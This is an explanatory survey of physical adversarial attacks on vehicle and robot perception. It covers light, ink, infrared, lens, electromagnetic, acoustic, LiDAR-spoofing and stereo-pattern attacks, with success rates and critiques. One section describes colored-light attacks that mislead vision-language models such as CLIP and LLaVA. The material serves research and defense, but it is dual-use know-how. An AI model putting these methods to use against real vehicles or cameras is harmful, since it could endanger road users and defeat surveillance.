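Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, use the same kind of search for a triangle of colored light, which they describe with nine numbers. Two numbers place a circle in the picture, one sets its radius, three give angles for the triangle's corners on the circle, and three set the color. The search starts with 50 random triangles and scores each by how far it lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and how widely it spreads the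 remaining confidence over wrong labels. It combines numbers from the better triangles, changes some at random, and repeats this for at most 200 generations, or about 10,000 trials. Because the scores guide the search, it can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, which would number a billion even with just ten values for each of the nine numbers. The search uses no gradients, so the attacker does not have to know the model's parameters.

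Such a small search can succeed because distance and blur would have erased most of the detail it leaves out. However, it gives the attacker less control over which wrong answer the model produces. Gnanasambandam and colleagues object that an earlier laser-beam attack was untargeted and could be almost arbitrarily strong, whereas their projected patterns were targeted and weaker.

Hu calls the laser spots covert, but people in a survey by Irshad and colleagues thought images from an earlier laser attack looked much less natural than real signs.

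### Fluorescent ink

Observers can also trace a visible beam to the person aiming it. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead draws the pattern on the sign in fluorescent ink, which absorbs ultraviolet light and emits part of the energy as visible light. The ink is almost transparent without an ultraviolet lamp, although it became slightly more visible over five days of testing. The attacker can therefore prepare a sign in advance and switch on the lamp when a particular car approaches.

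The search represents each ink spot as a circle with seven parameters: two for position, one for radius, three for color and one for opacity. It uses particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly moves a group of candidate patterns toward the best ones found so far. The search averages over viewing conditions and needs only the model's outputs. In digital tests with a single circle, it succeeded on 99 to 100 percent of images against each of eight sign classifiers.

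For the physical test, the team put a sign on a closed road, placed a lamp two meters away and recorded video with the cameras of a Tesla Model Y. They then ran the video through separate models on a computer, so the results don't measure Tesla's own sign recognition. A frame counted as a success only if the model was right with the lamp off and wrong with it on. The team tested hiding attacks, appearing attacks on blank signs and attacks that change a sign's label. Each row of the table uses roughly 3,700 to 4,400 frames.

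| Ambient light | Appearing, YOLOv3 | Appearing, Faster R-CNN | Hiding, YOLOv3 | Hiding, Faster R-CNN | Wrong label, four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.31% | 98.66% | 91.59% | 87.81% | 98.93–100% |
| 500 lux | 98.72% | 93.41% | 83.64% | 80.09% | 95.38–99.35% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.22% | 88.31% | 69.19% | 64.91% | 92.15–94.26% |
| 2,000 lux | 94.06% | 86.10% | 53.81% | 48.43% | 84.03–90.59% |
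| 3,000 lux | 89.63% | 83.39% | 31.48% | 25.92% | 74.59–84.12% |

Ambient light increases fifteenfold from the top row to the bottom, so the glow becomes one-fifteenth as strong relative to the rest of the sign. Hiding suffers most because the glow has to overpower the printed sign, which daylight makes easier to detect. On a blank board, a glowing outline has no printed sign to overpower, and success against YOLOv3 fell by less than nine points. The brightest level in this test was 3,000 lux, well below ordinary daylight, although Yuan and colleagues write that appearing attacks work even in clear daylight.

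Other conditions reduced success less sharply. As the car's speed rose from zero to 15 km/h, the success rate of appearing attacks on Faster R-CNN fell from 91 to 77 percent of frames, and that of attacks on the GoogleNet classifier fell from 100 to 83 percent. With the camera up to 20 meters away, one simple classifier erred in more than 91 percent of frames, but a larger one, Inception v3, erred in 70 to 77 percent at the greatest distances. Inception v3's error rate rose with the strength of the lamp, from 77 percent with the weakest to more than 97 percent with the strongest.

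The team also tried to attack only the second of several passing cars. This mostly worked but sometimes failed while the car was still far from the sign. The lamp has to stay close to the sign because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light. An attacker could hide a lamp by the road or shine one from a car behind the target, but either takes preparation beyond applying the invisible ink.

#### A change to the object or to the light?

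Fluorescence adds a term to the formula for brightness:

$$I = R \times A + F \times U$$

$F$ is the ink's ability to turn ultraviolet light into visible light, and $U$ is the ultraviolet light that reaches it. If either is zero, the false pattern disappears, so the attack requires a change to both the object and the light. The attack changes the scene rather than the camera, since a bystander would see the glow and an ideal camera would record it.

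Whether the ink or the lamp matters more depends on the purpose of the classification. For finding and removing the attack, the ink matters more, because it stays on the sign and an inspector with an ultraviolet lamp could find it long after the attacker had left. Removing the attacker's lamp would leave the sign ready for another attack, whereas cleaning off the ink would end the danger. For predicting whether the attack works at a given hour, however, it behaves like a light attack, because its strength depends on the ratio of the glow to the ambient light. Yuan and colleagues describe the ink as "triggered" by the lamp, but this is not a backdoor trigger, since nobody has interfered with the model's training.

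### Infrared light

The silicon in camera chips also responds to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. When a near-infrared lamp shines on a sign, people see no change, but a camera without an infrared filter records a brighter sign, often with a shift in color. By the ideal-camera check, this is an attack on the device, but in practice the attacker lights an object and competes with ambient light, as with a projector. Wei, Pu and colleagues trace the approach to at least 2018, when Zhou and colleagues deceived face recognition with infrared lamps in a hat.

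Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared lamp on road signs through a transparent film with printed squares. The squares block the infrared, so those parts of the sign keep their normal appearance while the rest changes color. The team model each color channel $c$ of the resulting picture as

$$\text{IR}_c = \text{VIS}_c + \rho_c \times \text{VIS}_{\text{red}}$$

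$\text{VIS}$ is the picture without infrared. The factor $\rho_c$, which the team measured at different light levels, shrinks as ambient light increases. The search selects which squares in a grid to block. It starts with a random set, swaps some squares for others, and keeps the new set if the classifier's scores move toward the attacker's goal. It swaps fewer squares as it goes on.

Earlier infrared attacks on signs used large laser spots, which gave the attacker too few options to select a particular wrong answer. A grid with hundreds of positions makes such targeted attacks possible. In simulation, the attack caused higher speed limit signs to be classified as the lowest limit in 96.1 percent of images at 10 lux, 92.5 percent at 2,000 lux and 41.1 percent at 4,000 lux. It caused stop signs to be classified as a chosen speed limit less often, in 76.4 percent of images at 10 lux and 15.1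 percent at 4,000 lux.

The physical tests used ten perturbations for each goal, at about 1,000 lux. In a basement, all ten worked for every goal. In a parking lot, all ten made the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit, nine made it label a speed limit as a lower one, and eight made it label a speed limit as a higher one. The team then drove a camera past the signs and cropped the signs from the video frames for classification. The classifier labeled the stop sign as the chosen speed limit in 96.3 percent of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5 percent at 30 km/h. The team did not test higher speeds, for safety reasons. Headlights made no significant difference, since European rules allow them to add only about 22 lux at the height of a sign nine meters away.

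#### Whether the camera has a filter

Zimmer and colleagues assume the camera has no infrared filter, since a filter would remove the attacker's light before it reached the chip. Researchers disagree about how common these filters are. Yuan and colleagues cite research organizations and manufacturers to argue that most commercial cameras have them, which makes infrared attacks easy to stop. Zimmer and colleagues say that cars such as the Tesla Model 3 often lack them because filters add cost and weaken vision at night.

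Both claims could be true, because "commercial cameras" is a much wider group than cameras in cars. The experiments do not settle the matter, because they used stand-alone cameras, including one model the team had chosen without an infrared filter, rather than a production car's own camera. Shining an infrared lamp at a particular car's camera and checking the output would show whether infrared gets through.

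#### Hiding motion

Surveillance cameras may be easier targets, since many need infrared sensitivity to work in the dark. You, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, use lamps on a moving object to interfere with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of a picture moves between two frames. The estimate relies on the assumption that an object keeps the same brightness from one frame to the next. In one dimension, the relation is

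$$I_x\,\Delta x + I_t = 0$$

$I_x$ is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, $\Delta x$ is the movement in pixels, and $I_t$ is the change in brightness at a fixed point between the frames. Suppose a surface gets 2 units brighter per pixel toward the right and moves 3 pixels to the right. Brightness at a fixed point then drops by 6, and the formula correctly gives a movement of 3. If a lamp adds 6 units in the second frame, the drop disappears and the formula gives a movement of zero. Modern networks use more elaborate matching, but a sudden change in brightness can still disturb it. (Other attacks use flicker within a single frame to exploit the camera's row-by-row readout.)

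The team mounted nine lamps on a plastic plate and moved it along a track in a closed box. A genetic algorithm tried different brightness settings on the real lamps while the plate stood still, and a small network learned from the results to choose settings quickly enough for a moving plate. The team's "invisibility" score approaches 1 as the estimated motion becomes blank. At a typical setting, the score for the flow network RAFT was 0.919 with the attack and 0.820 without it.

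The high score under attack is less impressive when compared with the score without an attack. The camera was never more than 120 centimeters from the plate, and the attack weakened when the box was brightly lit. You et al. did not connect the flow network to a tracker or an alarm, so they showed that the motion estimate became less accurate, but not whether a person with such lamps could get past a real surveillance system.

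### Colored light and vision-language models

Zhao and colleagues use a triangle of light to attack vision-language models, including CLIP. CLIP turns a picture and each possible label into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose numbers best match the picture's. The team compared the triangle with two earlier attacks designed for road signs, one that imitates shadows and one that imitates patches of natural light. The table shows the accuracy of four CLIP versions on 300 photographs with each pattern added digitally.

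| Model | No attack | Natural light | Shadow | Colored triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 94% | 84% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 97% | 95% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 93% | 79% | 11% |

The altered pictures also made models less accurate at answering questions about images. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68 percent of questions correctly without the attack and 24 percent with it, as graded by GPT-4. One model changed its count of the bears in a picture from three to about 100. The targets were open models released by 2024, so the results do not establish how well current frontier models would perform under the same attack.

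The digital test may also exaggerate what a flashlight can do, because real light can only raise a pixel's color values, while the digital triangle may have lowered some of them. The triangle was a color with a transparency of 50 percent. If the software averaged that color with the picture beneath it, a triangle with no green in it would lower the green value of a nearly white pixel from 240 to 120.

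For the physical test, the team shone a flashlight through colored plastic and a paper cutout onto everyday objects and filmed them for five to seven seconds. The light made models give wrong labels, captions and answers. One model, for example, called a backpack a vase. EVA-CLIP went from the most resistant in the digital test to among the more vulnerable under real light, while OpenAI CLIP went from the most vulnerable to among the more resistant. The test used so few objects that this change may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rank models by digital lighting tests.

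Zhao and colleagues present their work as the first physical attack on vision-language models, although Burbano and colleagues had already tested printed signs in 2025. Those signs depend on the model reading the words correctly, whereas Zhao and colleagues' colored triangle contains no message and disrupts recognition of the object itself.

### Shadows, reflections and the objection from daylight

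These results support the common objection that light attacks need darkness and careful aiming. The fluorescent ink and infrared lamp attacks both lost much of their effect at a few thousand lux, and both needed a lamp near the sign. But cars also drive in the dark, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that an attacker would choose the hours between 4 p.m. and midnight, when poor visibility already makes accidents more likely. Aiming at a sign is also easier than aiming at a moving car's camera, because the sign stays still. Zimmer and colleagues aligned their lamp by hand before each experiment and did not have to move it again.

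Shadow and reflection attacks don't need darkness, because they block or redirect sunlight instead of having to overpower it. Suppose a sign receives 25,000 lux, 20,000 directly from the sun and the rest from the sky. An object that blocks the sun leaves 5,000 lux, so the shaded part is a fifth as bright as the rest. A flat mirror that reflects 90 percent of the direct sunlight onto the sign adds up to 18,000 lux, which makes the lit part up to 72 percent brighter. If the sun and the sky both became twice as bright, these ratios would stay the same.

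The attacker is left to optimize mostly shape and position. Three corners define a triangular shadow, so six numbers describe it completely. A reflection has similar parameters, and colored film over the mirror lets the attacker choose its color too. Zhao and colleagues note that one earlier attack with reflected light was limited to a particular kind of right triangle.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, shadows lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points and patches of natural light by at most 3. These modest drops are weak evidence against sunlight attacks, because Zhao and colleagues used the attacks as a baseline for their own method and tested them on CLIP models instead of the sign classifiers they were designed for. The patterns were also digital, so the results are no evidence about real sunlight. Shadows may also be conspicuous. Images from a shadow attack did even worse than the laser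 images in Irshad and colleagues' survey, and Yuan and colleagues point out that the object casting the shadow can itself attract attention.

Aiming is also harder when the light source is the sun, which moves across the sky by up to 15 degrees an hour. The beam from a fixed mirror turns at the same rate. On a 60-centimeter sign five meters from the mirror, the bright patch would drift by as much as two centimeters a minute and could cross the sign in about half an hour. A shadow from an object one meter away would move about a fifth as fast. The attacker would have to keep adjusting the mirror or the object, or attack during a short period of clear weather.

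## Attacks on cameras, LiDAR and other sensors

Sensor attacks corrupt a sensor's measurement of the road without changing the road itself. An attacker can introduce a false signal into a camera at the lens, at the chip while it collects light, in the wiring that carries the chip's voltages, or through the small moving parts that keep the picture steady. Attackers can also exploit the way LiDAR and stereo cameras calculate distance. LiDAR uses the timing of echoes, and a stereo camera uses the differences between two pictures. Sensor attacks are evasion, like attacks with stickers and lamps.

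### At the lens

Adversarial camera stickers put small colored dots on a camera's lens, positioned so that the smudges they create in the image mislead the model. A dot on the glass is much too close to come into focus. Because each point of the scene sends light through the whole width of the lens, the dot tints a little of the light from many points and shows up as a wide, faint smudge.

The smudges appear in every picture, and anyone who inspects the lens can find the sticker. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) replaced the sticker with a scratch, which looks like normal wear and has almost no effect in ordinary light. When a headlight or a glint of sun hits the scratch, some of the light scatters sideways and leaves a bright streak across the picture. The streak can mislead monocular depth models, which estimate distance from a single picture. One picture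 doesn't determine distance, so these models rely on clues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground, and a streak can disturb all of them.

The attacker cannot put the streak wherever they like. He and colleagues describe a straight scratch by two numbers:

$$x\cos\alpha + y\sin\alpha = b$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are positions on the glass, $\alpha$ sets the direction of the scratch, and $b$ is its distance from the center. The optics determine the streak, which runs in the direction of the scratch. Its center is the point closest to the light source on the scratch's line as projected into the picture. With two scratches, the attacker chooses four numbers. The search tries different values on a surrogate model and keeps those that most change a vehicle's estimated distance. It averages this change over a series of frames because the scratches cannot be adjusted later.

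He and colleagues first added simulated streaks to recorded driving scenes. The table gives the nighttime results as the change in estimated distance relative to the true distance.

| Depth model | Random scratches | Optimized to look closer | Optimized to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

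The random scratches show that ordinary damage can also cause errors. With MonoDepth2, they made vehicles look closer on average, by nearly as much as the scratches optimized for the opposite effect made them look farther away. The optimized scratches kept 24 to 92 percent of their effect on scenes and vehicles not used in the search, as long as the vehicles were at similar distances and angles. Detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles were harder to mislead, with shifts of at most 8.5 percent.

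For the physical test, the team engraved scratches into clear covers and filmed a car approaching two stationary cameras, one with a scratched cover and one with an undamaged cover. The effect was strongest at around 20 meters, where the most successful attack raised the estimate from about 20 meters to about 26. When the car approached at night with its lights off, the scratched cover changed the estimates by less than 2 percent on average, which is good evidence that the streaks caused the errors. The team had no independent measurement of the car's distance, so it compared all estimates with those from the camera with the undamaged cover.

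An attacker needs time alone with the car to make the scratch, but doesn't have to be there when it takes effect. He and colleagues call the light source a trigger, but as with the fluorescent ink, the term does not make the attack a backdoor.

Tape over a sensor can also shift its apparent viewpoint. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes such an attack, which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026 as "Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors". The attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over a camera or a LiDAR, both reachable from outside the car.

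Simple geometry explains why a small shift would matter. A camera or LiDAR measures the direction from which light arrives, and software turns that direction into a position. Suppose a film bent all incoming light by an angle $\varepsilon$. An object at distance $r$ would then appear to be displaced sideways by

$$r \tan \varepsilon$$

A bend of 2 degrees would make an object 30 meters away appear about one meter to the side, possibly in the wrong lane. The picture could look normal, so a model might recognize every object correctly and still get their positions wrong.

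### While the chip collects light

Engineers call the row-by-row readout of many camera chips a rolling shutter. Row number $i$ starts to collect light at time $t_i$, a short delay $\tau$ after the row above it, and continues for the exposure time $T$:

$$E_i = \int_{t_i}^{t_i + T} L(t)\,dt, \qquad t_i = t_0 + i\,\tau$$

$E_i$ is the light that row $i$ collects, and $L(t)$ is the brightness of the scene at time $t$. Under steady light, every row collects the same amount. Under a flickering lamp, rows exposed mostly while it is bright collect more than rows exposed mostly while it is dark. If the lamp flickers ten times while the camera captures the rows from top to bottom, the picture has ten bright stripes and ten dark ones.

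The stripes disappear if the exposure lasts for a whole number of flickers, because every row then collects the same mixture of bright and dark. A long exposure leaves only faint stripes because it averages over many flickers. Darkness helps the attacker by making the lamp stronger relative to other light, but it also leads cameras to use longer exposures, which weaken the stripes.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier rolling-shutter attacks that added adversarial stripes, made objects disappear or changed the apparent color of traffic lights. To change only part of the picture, an attacker must time the light to reach the camera while the rows for that part are exposed.

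#### Pulsed light and high dynamic range

FLASH, Domeke and colleagues' own attack, exploits the timing between whole exposures instead of between rows. A dark road with bright headlights has a greater range of brightness than a single exposure can capture. High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras often solve this by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession. The short ones keep detail in the headlights, the long ones keep detail in the dark parts, and software merges them into one picture.

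The merging only works if the light stays the same during all the exposures. For example, a surface might give a value of 5 in a 1-millisecond exposure and 80 in a 16-millisecond one, both of which correspond to 5 per millisecond. If a pulse of light adds another 80 to the long exposure and misses the short one, the long exposure gives 10 per millisecond and the short one still gives 5, so the software has contradictory measurements of the same surface.

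The result depends on the camera, and manufacturers keep their methods for merging exposures secret. Under attack, some cameras produced a brighter picture, while others produced a nearly black one. The black pictures may occur because the contaminated exposure makes the scene seem much too bright, and later processing darkens everything to compensate.

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors and compared the pulses with steady light and with flashes at random frequencies. For each comparison, the table gives the share of frames that were at least 80 percent darker with the pulses.

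| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (without HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Measuring the darkening against steady light exaggerates it. In one comparison with the Wyze camera, the typical brightness value was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. A frame that looked exactly like the unlit scene would have counted as more than 80 percent darker than the one under steady light. The pulses still made the picture slightly darker than no added light did, which is the best evidence that their timing matters, since added light would normally brighten it. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulses,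 but in none of the 20 trials with steady light or random flashes.

The evidence for the Raspberry Pi Module 3 is weaker, because its 8.0 percent is close to the 6.3 percent from a camera that was not using HDR. Strong flashing light can evidently disturb a camera even without conflicting exposures.

Ambient light weakens the pulsed lamp's effect, as it does a projector's. In simulated daylight, the attack changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8 percent even at the shortest distance. The team also aimed the pulses at a parked car with a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. A traffic cone appeared less than half as bright as normal in 23 percent of frames, but a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on an open road and a red one when an object blocked the way,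 but showed neither during the attack. Domeke and colleagues did not examine the software's internal state, and do not claim that it failed to detect the objects or would have driven into them.

### In the electronics and moving parts

Each cell on a camera chip produces a small voltage that depends on how much light it receives. The voltage travels through amplifiers to a converter, which turns it into a number. Wires and circuits also pick up radio waves, as an antenna does, so a strong electromagnetic signal can add a voltage of its own:

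$$V_{\text{measured}} = V_{\text{light}} + V_{\text{induced}}$$

The converter receives only the sum and cannot separate the two parts. Software checks for altered files do not help either, because the numbers were already wrong when the camera recorded them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used electromagnetic interference to produce rainbow-like bands of color in pictures. In most image sensors, each cell lies behind a red, green or blue filter, and the image processor combines neighboring cells to calculate the full color at each point. If an induced voltage raises the readings from red cells more than those from their green and blue neighbors, that part of the picture becomes too red. The false colors remained after image processing and caused significant errors in current object detectors.

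Electromagnetic signal injection can leave evidence on the image sensor. Some of the sensor's pixels are covered to block all light, and the camera normally uses them as a reference for black. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes monitoring these pixels for unusual signals, since a signal there cannot have come from the scene.

#### Sound

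Many cameras have a motion sensor and a stabilizer that shifts the lens to cancel out shaking. The sensor contains a microscopic weight on springs, which moves when the camera does. Sound at the weight's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the sensor registers motion that isn't happening. The stabilizer then moves the lens to compensate, which blurs the picture.

The blur has an unusual shape, which *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) derives from the vibration. If the lens swings back and forth, its displacement at time $t$ is

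$$d(t) = \alpha \sin(\omega t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the greatest displacement and $\omega$ sets the speed of the vibration. The lens moves fastest through the middle and slows down before turning around at each end. It spends a third of its time in the outermost 13 percent of its range, so most objects get two distinct edges instead of one soft smear. A detector or tracker may therefore have to deal with a ghostly double outline. The effect is limited to sounds near the natural frequency of the particular motion sensor, and the stabilizer can shift the picture only slightly, by about 1 to 3 percent of its width.

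Cameras without stabilizers can also be vulnerable to sound, which can shake the camera itself. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) found that low-frequency sound blurred and distorted such a camera's images enough to make the detector YOLOv11 less accurate. The experiment used one camera model and a sound source in a fixed position, so it is weak evidence about cameras on moving vehicles.

Sound can have a larger effect on a camera in a gimbal, a motorized mount that turns the whole camera to keep it steady. *Banshee* (2026) attacks gimbals that follow a moving target, such as those on drones. The sound creates a false motion signal, which makes the motors swing the camera when it should stay still. Trackers usually look for the target near its last position in the picture, so if a sudden swing puts a different object there, the tracker may follow that object from then on. Deblurring software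 is of limited use because the swing is much larger than the motion that causes ordinary blur.

### False echoes in LiDAR

The laser pulse that a LiDAR times travels to the object and back, so it covers twice the distance. If $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the delay before the echo returns, then

$$2 \times \text{distance} = c\,t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{distance} = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Light travels about 0.3 meters in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has therefore traveled about 60 meters, to an object 30 meters away and back. If the sensor accepts a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds late, it places the point 15 meters too far away, or 15 meters too close if the pulse is early by the same amount. The LiDAR repeats this measurement in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of separate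 points.

Spoofing works because a pulse from another laser at the same wavelength looks just like an echo. In a point injection attack, which is a kind of appearing attack, the attacker times pulses so that the false points form an object, usually a car. Timing is the main difficulty, since an error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimeters, and echoes from the front and back of a 4.5-meter car arrive only 30 nanoseconds apart. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which concerns malicious code hidden inside a LiDAR, lists three requirements for spoofing from outside: precise aim, close synchronization with the scan, and continuous interaction with the sensor. All three are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle.

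Point removal is a hiding attack. A common method sends out pulses much more often than the LiDAR does. As *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains, nearly every measurement then includes several false echoes, which overwhelm the real one. The points that should have formed a car end up at random distances, leaving no car-shaped cluster for a detector to find. This requires much less precise timing than injection, but the random points can reveal that something is wrong. A refined version sends pulses only while the LiDAR is scanning toward the object to be hidden, which leaves the rest of the point cloud intact.

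Researchers have greatly increased the number of false points they can inject into LiDAR data. According to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), an early attack injected 140 points, while a later one, PLA-LiDAR, injected up to 4,200 and made two older detectors report false objects in 51 to 98 percent of cases. PhantomLidar injected 16,000 points using electromagnetic interference instead of light, which shows that a LiDAR's electronics, like a camera's, are vulnerable to such interference.

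Spoofing can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many robots find their position by comparing each new LiDAR scan with earlier ones and calculating the movement that best aligns them, as part of simultaneous localization and mapping. Suppose a robot moves forward one meter between scans, and 70 percent of the points correctly indicate that movement while the other 30 percent are false and indicate none. A simple least-squares calculation would estimate a movement of 0.7 meters. After ten such scans, these 0.3-meter errors would leave the robot's estimate three meters behind its true position.

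Earlier attacks often failed in cities and indoors because real points from buildings and other fixed objects usually outweigh the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) increased the success rate there by changing the shape and position of the false points over time to exploit how the alignment works.

An attacker can also create false LiDAR points without a laser, as Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) did with mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving*. When a LiDAR's pulse hits a mirror, it can bounce onto another object and return by the same route. The distance calculation assumes a straight path, so the LiDAR places that object behind the mirror. If the mirror sends the pulse into empty space, no echo comes back and the mirrored surface may disappear from the point cloud. This attack counts as a change to the scene under the check that compares the real device with an ideal one,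 because a bystander would see the mirror and even a LiDAR with perfect timing would record the longer path.

### The ATLAS benchmark

Most earlier spoofing studies tested detectors that are now several years old. ATLAS (Adversarial Temporal LiDAR Attack Suite) tests nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026 against simulated attacks. It uses 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The simulated attacker alternates between attacking and pausing, for about three seconds each.

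To inject a false vehicle, the researchers copied the points of a real vehicle from another recording and placed them in the road ahead. They removed any false points that would have been behind a real object, and any real points that the false vehicle would have blocked. To remove a real vehicle, they deleted 90 to 100 percent of the points in its direction, at rates that earlier researchers had measured with physical equipment. Each trial was one target in one frame. An injection succeeded if the detector drew a box that closely matched the false vehicle, and a removal succeeded if no box closely matched the real one.

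The table shows seven of the nine detectors. Accuracy is each detector's score on normal data, out of 100. The injection results are for a false parked car made of 500 to 1,000 points, and the removal results are for the widest sector tested, 60 degrees.

| Detector | Frames used | Accuracy | Injection success | Removal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
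| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors that score better on normal data resist removal better but are more vulnerable to injection. In the table, the number of frames seems to matter more for injection than accuracy does. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f but uses only one frame, and injection succeeded against it much less often. Injection succeeded more often against CenterPoint-4f than against DSVT, although CenterPoint-4f, which uses four frames, is less accurate.

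Part of the removal trend may also come from how ATLAS counts successes. Its stated rule does not exclude vehicles that a detector would have missed without the attack, and better detectors miss fewer vehicles. With a 20-degree sector, the attack removed every point, so it succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of cases against all the detectors.

Using several frames did not make detectors discount a sudden change. When the attack removed points in a 40-degree sector from only the current frame, CenterPoint-4f missed the vehicle about 47 percent of the time, even though its three earlier frames were normal. The rate rose to about 90 percent when all four frames were under attack, then fell to about 15 percent once the current frame was normal again, while the three earlier ones were still corrupted. The current frame evidently affects detection much more than the earlier frames do.

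#### Copy and paste in training

The researchers' main explanation for the vulnerability to injection is a common training method called ground-truth sampling. Recorded drives contain few examples of some objects, so developers copy the points of a labeled car from one scene and paste them into another. This gives the detector more cars to learn from and improves its score on normal data. But the pasted cars often appear where a real LiDAR could not record them, such as behind a wall. The detector is therefore trained to report car-shaped groups of points that don't belong in the scene, and an injected car is also such a group.

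To test whether memory was to blame instead, the researchers gave PHiM a form of memory that compares each new measurement with what the detector expects to find there. If the main problem were false points building up in memory late in the process, this early check should have helped. It made removal attacks slightly less successful, but injection attacks became more successful in five of six settings, by up to 6 percentage points.

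This supports the explanation only indirectly, since the memory module could have had other effects on how PHiM treats unusual points. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test the explanation more directly. There is also a simpler explanation for at least part of the result, which is that the false cars are copies of real ones, so a detector that recognizes real cars well from a few points will tend to recognize the copies too. If so, changing the training method alone would not solve the problem.

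The whole benchmark is a simulation, and real equipment may produce less regular points than copied recordings. LoGoNet's result is still notable because it also uses camera pictures, which showed no car, and it accepted the false one in 37 percent of cases. (An attacker could also send matching false signals to both sensors, as *SoK* (2026) did in simulation with infrared light and LiDAR.)

### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

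A stereo camera estimates distance from two pictures taken side by side, much as people do with two eyes. Suppose a point lies at depth $Z$ in front of the cameras and at a distance $X$ to the right of the left camera. The right camera is a distance $B$, the baseline, from the left one. If $f$ is the focal length of both cameras in pixels, similar triangles give the point's horizontal position in each picture:

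$$x_{\text{left}} = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad x_{\text{right}} = \frac{f(X-B)}{Z}$$

The difference between these positions is the disparity. Subtracting the second from the first removes $X$ and gives

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{fB}{Z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Z = \frac{fB}{\text{disparity}}$$

With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 meters, $fB$ is 84. A disparity of 8.4 pixels corresponds to a depth of 10 meters, and a disparity of 4.2 pixels corresponds to 20 meters. The same error in disparity causes a larger error in depth when the object is farther away. If the measured disparity is one pixel too small, an object at 10 meters seems to be at 11.4 meters, but one at 20 meters seems to be at 26.3 meters.

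To measure the disparity, software takes a small area of the left picture and looks for the most similar area in the right one. This works well for a license plate, which has no other match nearby. A row of identical stripes has many. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this with a matching cost $C$, which is low when two areas look alike:

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

Here $x$ is a position in the left picture, $d$ is the disparity, $s$ is the width of one repetition in pixels, and $n$ is any whole number. If the true disparity is 8.4 pixels and the pattern repeats every 4.2 pixels, disparities of 4.2 and 12.6 pixels fit equally well, so the software could place the stripes at 20, 10 or 6.7 meters.

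Small details of the two pictures decide which match the software chooses. Suppose it first compares only shifts by whole pixels. The true shift is 8.4 pixels, so a shift of 8 is close but leaves the stripes slightly out of line. A shift of 21 lines them up exactly, because it equals the true shift plus three repetitions of the 4.2-pixel pattern. The software therefore chooses 21 and places the stripes at 4 meters instead of 10.

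In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can control how far away an obstacle appears to a stereo camera by using simple repeating patterns, without optimizing them against a neural network. They trace this weakness to the way stereo cameras divide pictures into pixels and to the cameras' calibration. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. They found similar weaknesses in two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo pictures with LiDAR.

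University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that projects a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle appear closer than it is. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. Simulations suggest that the attack also works at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The opposite error could be more dangerous, since a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle may brake too late.

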